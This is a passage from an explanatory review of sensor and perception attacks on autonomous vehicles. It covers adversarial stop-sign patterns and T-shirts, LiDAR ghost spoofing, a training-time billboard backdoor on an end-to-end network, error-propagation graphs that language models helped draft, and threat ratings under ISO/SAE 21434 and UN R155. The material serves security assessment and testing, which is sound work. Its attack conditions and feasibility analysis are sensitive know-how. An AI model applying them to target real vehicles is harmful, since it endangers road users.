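Wang and colleagues then redesigned the printed patterns to work at distances where the vehicle still has room to stop. At constant speed, a vehicle spends as much time between 40 and 35 metres from the sign as between 10 and 5, so the sign looks small for most of the approach. Because the sign's width in the image, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, the number of frames in which it has a given width is proportional to 1/*s*². Earlier designs had treated all widths as equally common.

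The table gives each result for the original pattern first and the redesigned one second.

| Detector | Sign missed, average over distance | Violations at 40 km/h | Violations at 48 km/h | Violations at 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71% / 88% | 0% / 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 53% / 70% | 0% / 40% | 0% / 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 41% / 62% | 0% / 10% | 0% / 80% | 0% / 100% |

An increase of about 20 percentage points at the component level could raise the violation rate from zero to 100 per cent. The dashes apparently mark speeds at which the vehicle also ran an unaltered sign. That is hard to reconcile with the study's first set of results, which lists no violations at any speed without an attack.

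The attack's success also depended on the vehicle's braking limit and tracker settings. At 56 km/h, one of the original patterns caused no violations if the vehicle could brake at 6 m/s². With braking limited to 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with Autoware's. The vehicle needs about 20 metres to stop at 6 m/s² and 36 metres at 3.4 m/s², so with gentler braking it must detect the sign from farther away. The pattern hid the sign more often at those distances, in 96 per cent of frames at 30 to 35 metres compared with 12 per cent at 20 to 25 metres.

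Hiding a pedestrian worked better, even without a redesign. A T-shirt with an existing printed pattern led to collisions in an average of 47 per cent of simulated runs across three detectors and three speeds. But the comparison includes no runs with an ordinary T-shirt, so some of the collisions may be due to mistakes the detectors would have made anyway.

These results show that system-level success can't be estimated by reducing the component-level success rate by a fixed factor. An attack's effect on the vehicle also depends on whether it works at the distance where the vehicle has to start braking, so an attack with a low average success rate can be dangerous and one with a high average can be harmless.

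### Four commercial cars

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. Five years later, a larger test found that attacks which work on one car rarely work on another.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from best-selling brands in the United States. The researchers estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the traffic-sign recognition systems sold there in 2023. They did not know the cars' perception models, so they designed the altered signs using publicly available models. These tests also used altered objects, not signal spoofing.

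The researchers tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, and 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. Poor reproductions probably don't explain the gap, because two of the three rebuilt attacks performed about as well on the original models as the papers had claimed, and the third performed better.

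Yet attacks on certain functions succeeded every time. For one of these attacks, the original paper had reported a success rate below 20 per cent on other models. A low average across four cars therefore does not show that each one is safe.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to what they call spatial memorisation. Once a car has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign and its location until it drives past, whereas an ordinary tracker typically forgets an object within three seconds. An attacker trying to hide a sign therefore has to succeed every time the car could recognise it, but an attacker creating a false sign only has to succeed once.

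If a car has *n* independent chances to recognise a sign, and the attack succeeds at chance *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, then

*P*(sign stays hidden) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

*P*(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

If a car has 20 chances to detect a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time keeps it hidden for all 20 in only 12 per cent of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign 10 per cent of the time succeeds at least once in 88 per cent of approaches. When the researchers applied this reasoning to earlier hiding attacks, some with reported success rates of 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the perception model.

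The same memory would also hinder a laser attack that briefly hides a sign from the camera. But software cannot safely keep using its first observation of a traffic light or a stopped car until the autonomous vehicle has passed, because the light changes colour and the car may drive off.

The measure of success in these tests was whether the car displayed the sign to the driver. This covers the car's complete sign-recognition system, but not system-level success, meaning a change in how the car drives. A car may show a speed limit without obeying it, and the driver can still read the sign.

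### Safeguards missing from simplified software

Researchers often approximate a driving system by connecting a detector, a tracker and a neural predictor. Zhang and colleagues warn that results from such a pipeline may not carry over to complete software, which has safeguards such as Apollo's smoothing and use of lane markings. Apollo and Autoware both choose between several algorithms depending on the scene.

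Suppose an attack shifts the detected position of a car in the next lane half a metre sideways in a single frame. At ten frames per second, a predictor that compares the last two positions would calculate a sideways speed of 5 m/s and might forecast a collision. If the software first averages the last five positions, the calculated speed is 1 m/s.

Complete software can also have weaknesses that the simplified version lacks. The planner that stopped for boxes beside the road had received correct object detections, so a test that ended at the detector would have recorded no error. Testers should therefore test the complete software even when an attack fails at the component level.

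### Driving systems built as one network

Nearly all these results come from modular software. Tesla and others now use end-to-end networks on the road, although the 2022 survey described these networks as suitable only for demonstrations.

The survey lists four attacks on end-to-end driving models, none of which used false sensor signals. In one from 2018, an attacker tampered with the network's training so that a certain image on a roadside billboard would trigger the wrong behaviour. Zhang and colleagues left end-to-end systems out of their 2025 review, so neither review provides evidence on how end-to-end models respond to false LiDAR, camera or radar data.

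Results for Apollo may not apply to a system that drives with a single network. Such a network may have no tracker that waits for several detections before accepting an object. It may have learned to use earlier frames more strictly or more leniently than a tracker would, and its developers may not know which. A vehicle without LiDAR also cannot check a manipulated camera image against LiDAR data.

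Open-loop replay can show whether false data change such a system's planned path in the first moments. Studying later effects requires closed-loop tests, which must include any separate safety system. The Mercedes CLA and Waymo's vehicles both have one, so a test of the network alone would not represent them.

### Attacks outside experiments

The attacks on cars described so far were researchers' own experiments, so they cannot show whether anyone has maliciously attacked a vehicle's sensors on a public road. The satellite spoofing incidents that the FusionRipper researchers cited involved ships. A well-known remote attack on a Jeep, which Hallyburton and colleagues mention, went through the car's internet-connected systems rather than its sensors.

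Confirming a real attack would be difficult. If a robotaxi brakes for nothing and its records contain only the list of detected objects, a laser attack looks the same as an ordinary false positive. Investigators would need the raw sensor data from before and during the stop, which could show signs of an attack, such as the randomly scattered points that high-frequency removal leaves in a LiDAR scan. Other vehicles passing the same spot might have recorded the same interference. Investigators would also have to rule out a faulty sensor, reflections, and stray pulses from other cars, and then find evidence of intent.

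A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### A minimum test protocol

A convincing test of a sensor-level attack needs at least the following:

1. Before the first run, define what counts as success, such as a collision or braking above a stated limit. Choose several scenes and speeds, including some in which the attack seems likely to fail.
2. For every run with the attack, carry out a matching run without it, with the same starting position and traffic.
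3. Limit the false data to what somebody has measured on that sensor, including position errors, missed scans and the time needed to aim.
4. Use the complete software, with its normal fusion, tracking, prediction, planning and safety checks, and state the version and settings.
5. Repeat each condition from a fresh start. Processing one recording 100 times does not amount to 100 attacks.
6. Give a confidence interval for every success rate.
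7. Report every failure, including runs in which the attack never started or the attacker lost their aim.

Confidence intervals matter most when the number of runs is small. If an attack fails in all *n* independent runs, its true success rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an attack fails in every run, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26 per cent after ten runs, the number at each speed in the stop-sign study, and 10 per cent after 30 runs. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring the limit below 5 per cent.

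The crash rate without an attack is also uncertain. Suppose a vehicle crashes in 12 of 50 runs with an attack and in two of 50 without. The attack raised the crash rate by 20 percentage points, but if all the runs are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 33 points. Matching the runs by scene can narrow this range, because differences between scenes then affect both crash rates equally.

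Other researchers should also be able to repeat the test. Only one of the 12 security-conference papers on sensor attacks in the 2022 survey had published its attack code. The survey suggests sharing the software that models what an attacker can do to the sensor data. Others could then test a different vehicle or a new defence against the same simulated attacker without building the spoofing equipment.

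## Combining the stages into one assessment of risk

Nobody can run a closed-loop test for every combination of sensor, attack and road, so analysts have to assess the untested combinations from separate results on injection, detection, tracking and planning. Researchers have proposed two ways to combine these stages analytically. Car manufacturers use a third, which reduces all the stages to a few ratings.

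### Tracing routes from sensor to action

Xu and colleagues began with 12 functions that cars, drones and warehouse vehicles share, such as object detection, localisation and motion planning. They drew which function passes results to which, then traced every complete route from a sensor to the function that moves the vehicle. They call such a route an action flow and found 44. Many differ only in the sensor they start from, so the 44 reduce to 14 patterns. A LiDAR ghost car can follow two of these:

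- object detection → motion planning → motion control
- object detection → tracking → prediction → motion planning → motion control

For each pattern, they considered what an attacker could falsify and with what equipment. This produced the 103 attack vectors mentioned earlier, 77 of which they had not found in any previous work. In one of those 77, a false position makes the vehicle ignore a nearby car that it should have treated with caution.

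In some attacks, an error in one part of the driving software causes an error in another. A false satellite position, for example, can make the software look for a traffic light in the wrong part of the camera image and obey a light meant for another lane. Xu and colleagues found only three papers on attacks of this kind.

An unexplored threat in this count is an attack route that nobody has tested, so it may not work. Xu and colleagues expected many of the 77 to be easy because similar attacks already existed, but they put 36 in a group that still needed validation. They built two prototypes to support that group. In one, a drone close to a car made a LiDAR detector report the car too far to the left. In the other, posters and moved objects made a camera-based localisation program mistake a junction for a straight road it had already visited. Each prototype was a single example on recorded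 or simulated data and used physical objects instead of false signals.

The action flows also contain no conditions, so a ghost car five metres ahead follows the same path through the modules as one 60 metres ahead, although only the nearer one is likely to cause hard braking. Zhang and colleagues similarly criticise the paths for connecting modules without describing the errors passed between them.

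### Adding conditions to the routes

Zhang and colleagues' answer is the System Error Propagation Graph, published in 2025 and revised since. Its nodes are attacks, internal errors and physical consequences, and its edges state when one leads to the next. In their notation, a graph *G* consists of a set of nodes *V* and a set of transitions *T*:

*G* = (*V*, *T*), with *v* = (ID, type, attributes) and *t* = (ID, condition)

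A transition can start from several nodes at once. For example, if the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian only when both the camera and the LiDAR miss them, a single transition connects both errors to that failure.

Each node can have six attributes.

| Attribute | What it records |
|---|---|
| Precision | How well the attacker controls the error |
| Continuity | How reliably the error lasts from frame to frame |
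| Intensity | How far the error exceeds ordinary faults |
| Dynamic target | Whether the victim vehicle is moving |
| Dynamic impact | Whether the error changes over time, as when a ghost moves |
| Distance from impact to target | Whether the error is close to the victim, at medium range or far away |

Analysts add everything else as written notes, including what the attacker knows and which sensor has more influence in fusion.

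The full version has 27 rules for building a graph. By default, an error inherits the attributes of the error that caused it, and other rules then change them. For example, tracking can raise an error's continuity from medium to high, and prediction can turn an error at medium range into one close to the vehicle. For an error to cause a collision or braking, it must be close to the vehicle and the victim must be moving.

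Under these rules, a LiDAR ghost can cause hard braking in two ways. The direct path is:

LiDAR spoofing → the LiDAR detector reports a ghost → *if the LiDAR outweighs the camera*, the ghost enters the fused object list → *if the ghost is close and the victim is moving*, the planner decides to stop → hard braking

The prediction path has the same beginning but a longer route to the planner:

ghost in the fused object list → *if the ghost moves and has at least medium continuity*, the tracker follows it → *if continuity is now high*, the predictor forecasts a conflict close ahead → the planner decides to stop → hard braking

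Zhang and colleagues consider the prediction path more practical than faking a very close object. They define "close" as near enough to need an immediate response, so the distance depends on speed. At 60 km/h, stopping within 25 metres requires hard braking, at 5.6 m/s². Sato and colleagues created a ghost wall at about that distance on a moving car with an older LiDAR, so faking a close object may be more practical against such a sensor.

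The prediction path may also be harder than it appears in the graph. Under the rules, tracking upgrades medium continuity to high "by definition". Medium continuity includes both a ghost that the detector reports in half of all frames and one that it reports in a tenth of them. The graph treats them alike, although the tracker in the earlier example took about 80 times as long to confirm the less frequent one.

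The rule for this path sets no minimum precision either, although Zhang and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that such attacks need high precision. On a LiDAR with random timing, an attacker can't make a ghost car move smoothly, so the path probably fails at the tracker. An analyst would therefore need a separate graph for each type of sensor, even when the attack looks the same.

### Fifteen experts and four language models

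Two people built each graph independently, compared their versions and agreed on one. Zhang and colleagues then asked 15 vehicle security researchers to each review the graph of a paper they had written or knew well.

At least 90 per cent of the 15 reviewers rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, including the attack, the paths and the conditions. All of them found the paths sufficiently represented, and 93 per cent approved of the treatment of assumptions. Only eight reviewers (53 per cent) were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty. Because the sample is so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that figure runs from about 30 to 75 per cent.

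Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rating to keeping the graph simple and qualitative, and they recommend using the graph alongside realistic experiments. The rating matters for risk assessment because a graph can show that an attack path exists without showing whether it works once in two attempts or once in 2,000. The review also tested only whether the graphs matched the papers, not whether the attacks marked as feasible succeed on a vehicle.

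Seventy-three per cent of the reviewers said an expert takes less than an hour to build a graph for a familiar paper. To see whether software could speed this up, Zhang and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the definitions and the full text of a paper. They compared the three models in detail on one attack, and generated the graphs again with GPT-5 Thinking for the wider evaluation across papers.

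Every graph in that evaluation contained a complete chain from attack to consequence. Between 65 and 70 per cent had no structural errors, 25 to 30 per cent had one or two, and at most 5 per cent had more. Some errors were invented nodes or links that the paper did not support. The model seldom found mistakes in the human graphs.

It also proposed stronger attacks, and experts accepted 80 to 100 per cent of them where the paper gives a figure. However, these experts were the paper's own authors, and they judged the attacks without carrying them out. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may well make fewer errors. An expert would still have to check each link, since one invented link can make an impossible attack look feasible.

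### Writing the chain as probabilities

To get from possible paths to a risk, an analyst needs probabilities. For one attempt on one vehicle, let *I* mean that the attacker sustains the injection for long enough, *E* that it causes a perception error, *S* that the error survives fusion, tracking and prediction, *D* that the driving decision changes, and *H* that somebody comes to harm. If each event requires the previous ones, then

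*P*(*H*) = *P*(*I*) × *P*(*E* | *I*) × *P*(*S* | *I*, *E*) × *P*(*D* | *I*, *E*, *S*) × *P*(*H* | *I*, *E*, *S*, *D*)

The vertical bar means "given that". *P*(*E* | *I*), for instance, is the probability of a perception error given that the injection worked.

The probabilities in the next table are invented. The last column shows how many times larger the overall risk would be if that stage always succeeded.

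| Stage | Probability | Product so far | Possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained injection | 0.5 | 50% | 2 times |
| Perception error | 0.8 | 40% | 1.25 times |
| Survival | 0.3 | 12% | 3.3 times |
| Changed decision | 0.6 | 7.2% | 1.7 times |
| Harm | 0.05 | 0.36% | 20 times |

In this example, about one attempt in 280 (0.36 per cent) would hurt somebody. The probability of harm affects this overall risk most, because it is the smallest factor and has the most room to grow. If the attacker waits until another car is following closely, and this raises the probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.5, the overall risk rises to 3.6 per cent. The detector stage, which attack papers measure most often, has the least influence, and a perfect attack on it would raise the overall risk only to 0.45 per cent.

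Halving any of the five probabilities halves the risk, so the best stage for a defender to improve is the one whose probability is easiest to halve. The easiest change could still be to improve perception, or it could be to increase the gap to the car behind.

The formula describes one path. If a ghost can cause braking both directly and through prediction, an analyst has to add the probabilities of the two paths and subtract the probability that both succeed, which would otherwise be counted twice. The formula also leaves out the number of attempts per year, which nobody knows. Multiplying the result by that number would give the expected number of harmful attacks per year.

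### Why published success rates do not multiply

The formula needs conditional probabilities, but a paper that studies only one stage usually reports an average over its own test conditions. An injection rate from one paper and a braking rate from another are therefore usually unsuitable for filling in the table.

Suppose half of an attacker's targets are slow cars and half are fast. The laser stays on target for 90 per cent of the slow cars and 10 per cent of the fast ones. A ghost would cause dangerous braking in 10 per cent of the slow cars and 90 per cent of the fast ones. A paper on lasers would report an average of 50 per cent, and so would a paper on braking. Multiplying them gives 25 per cent, but the true rate is

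0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

or 9 per cent. The attack works mostly on the cars for which it matters least. If the laser instead worked best on the fast cars, the true rate would be 41 per cent, with the same two averages in the literature. The probability that the braking paper would have to supply is the one among cars that the laser can hit. In the original example this is 18 per cent.

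Published attack success rates measure different things. Some are calculated per scan and others per complete drive, and studies differ in how closely a ghost object must match its intended position to count as a success. Many detector studies assume perfect injection, so their rates do not apply to the imperfect patterns from a real laser.

An assessment can also count a stage twice. For example, the collision rate from the Apollo simulations by Sato and colleagues already accounts for the removal attack's measured failures and the detector's response. Multiplying that rate by a separate detection rate would count the detector's failures twice and make the attack look weaker than it was.

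Ranges would reflect the uncertainty better than single numbers, but they widen quickly when multiplied. Suppose the analyst keeps the invented values for perception and decision, but can only place injection between 0.1 and 0.9, survival between 0.1 and 0.6, and harm between 0.01 and 0.2. The overall risk is then between 0.005 and 5 per cent, a factor of about 1,000. The chain is still useful for choosing which unknown to measure next. For a final figure, a closed-loop test that measures several stages together is better than multiplying separate results.

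### How manufacturers rate a threat

The car industry uses coarse ratings, which makes sense when the uncertainty is this large. The main standard is ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles. Manufacturers widely use the 2021 edition, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security vendor VicOne.

Under the standard, an analyst describes the damage an attack could cause and the steps that lead to it. The analyst rates the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe, separately for safety, finances, operation and privacy, and rates the attack's feasibility as very low, low, medium or high. Impact and feasibility are combined into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

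Feasibility here means how little effort an attack takes, not how likely it is to succeed or whether anybody wants to try it. One common method assigns points for the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs, with more points for a harder attack.

This scheme has no separate rating for the middle of the probability chain, which is whether a ghost survives fusion and changes a decision. The analyst has to account for this when describing the attack steps. If the camera would expose the ghost, the attacker has to deceive the camera too, which takes more effort and lowers feasibility. An analyst who goes straight from "a laser can create a ghost" to "the car crashes" will overrate the risk. A propagation graph could help, since the analyst has to write down the steps in between to draw one.

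### What UN Regulation 155 requires

ISO/SAE 21434 provides a method, but the legal duty comes from UN Regulation No. 155. In countries that apply the regulation, a manufacturer needs cybersecurity type approval, which is official permission to sell a vehicle model. According to VicOne, this requirement applies to all new vehicles in the European Union from July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain from June 2026. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the regulation.

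*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, includes amendments up to Supplement 3, which took effect on 10 January 2025. Only the original UN texts have legal force, according to the journal. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a further proposal from May 2026 about ordinary equipment that people connect to a vehicle only for power. That proposal was still under informal review.

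A manufacturer must run a certified system for managing cyber risks, and the certificate lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, it must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the individual parts and how they interact, then add proportionate protections and test them. It must also detect attacks on its vehicles, report to the authority at least once a year, and keep data that investigators could use after an attack. That data could help distinguish a laser attack from an ordinary false positive, a problem described earlier.

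The regulation mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of the knowledge that approval staff should have, and does not prescribe it. But the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements map closely onto the standard.

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, and none of them mentions LiDAR, cameras or radar. Three entries come close:

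| Listed threat | Listed protection | Fit with a laser attack on LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed messages, including satellite navigation messages | Check that messages are authentic and intact | Poor, because an ordinary laser echo carries no proof of origin |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Poor, because the attacker does not log in to anything |
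| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Poor, because the attacker never touches the car |

The regulation's most relevant suggestion is to compare data from different sources. The annex recommends this for a different threat, the falsification of driving records, but sensor fusion can do essentially the same thing, with the limits described earlier.

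Manufacturers must still consider laser attacks despite these gaps, because the risk assessment has to include "any other relevant risk". If a listed protection is unsuitable, the manufacturer must find another. The regulation sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk, so whether a risk is accepted depends largely on the manufacturer's assessment and how closely the authority examines it.

### The same sensor error without an attacker

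ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is still not good enough for the situation. For example, low sun may blind a camera, or a LiDAR may detect the reflection of a car in a shop window. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cyberattacks instead, and ISO 26262 covers broken parts. The current edition of ISO 21448 dates from 2022, although the footnote in Regulation 155 still refers to its predecessor, ISO/PAS 21448.

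Analysts using ISO 21448 sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. They then try to reduce the known hazards and find unknown ones, for example by simulation and long test drives.

Some sensor attacks fall on the border between the two standards. Yahia and colleagues stopped a car with roadside mirrors, and a glass façade at the same angle might produce the same ghost object by accident. The vehicle could need the same improvement in either case, but the two risks need different estimates. Test drives can show how often a car meets a misleading reflection in ordinary traffic, but not how often somebody will put a mirror at the worst possible junction. A hazard that is acceptably rare under ISO 21448 may therefore still be easy for an attacker to exploit.

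### Rating a roadside ghost attack

Suppose an attacker at the roadside uses a laser to create a ghost obstacle about 25 metres ahead of a passing car. The car has an older LiDAR with predictable timing, and it could brake hard and be hit from behind. The next table uses the points that an annex to ISO/SAE 21434:2021 offers as guidance.

| Factor | Rating | Points | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to one month | 4 | Judgement |
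| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Partly research: specialist teams carried out the published attacks, but others might manage it |
| Knowledge of the vehicle | Public | 0 | Research: the scan pattern is available, and the attacker does not need the perception model |
| Opportunity | Moderate | 4 | Partly research: a passing car is in reach for seconds, but anyone can stand by a road |
| Equipment | Specially made | 7 | Research: hitting a moving car took an automatic tracking system |
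| **Total** | **Low feasibility** | **21** | |

In this scheme, 20 to 24 points mean low feasibility. The estimate of the time needed has the weakest support and the largest effect on the rating. If the attacker needs up to six months instead of one, time alone scores 17, the total rises to 34 and feasibility becomes very low. If somebody sold a ready-made device, a proficient user might need only a week and equipment that counts as specialised. The total would then fall to 12, which means high feasibility, even though the sensor and the car were the same.

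The impact rating depends even more on judgement. Physical tests support the claim that false objects can make a vehicle stop. The only evidence for the collision is a simulation by Yahia and colleagues at about 25 km/h, and there are no data on injuries. A safety rating of "major" seems reasonable in city traffic. On a motorway it might be "severe", but nobody has shown this attack at motorway speed.

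The standard lets companies choose how to combine the two ratings. For example, a company might give an attack with major impact a risk value of 2 if its feasibility is low and 4 if its feasibility is high. A ready-made device that raised the feasibility from low to high would then double the risk value. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their assessments current, so they would have to notice the change and rate the attack again. Until they did, the attack could also get less outside scrutiny, because the approval authority focuses its tests on the risks that the manufacturer has rated as high.
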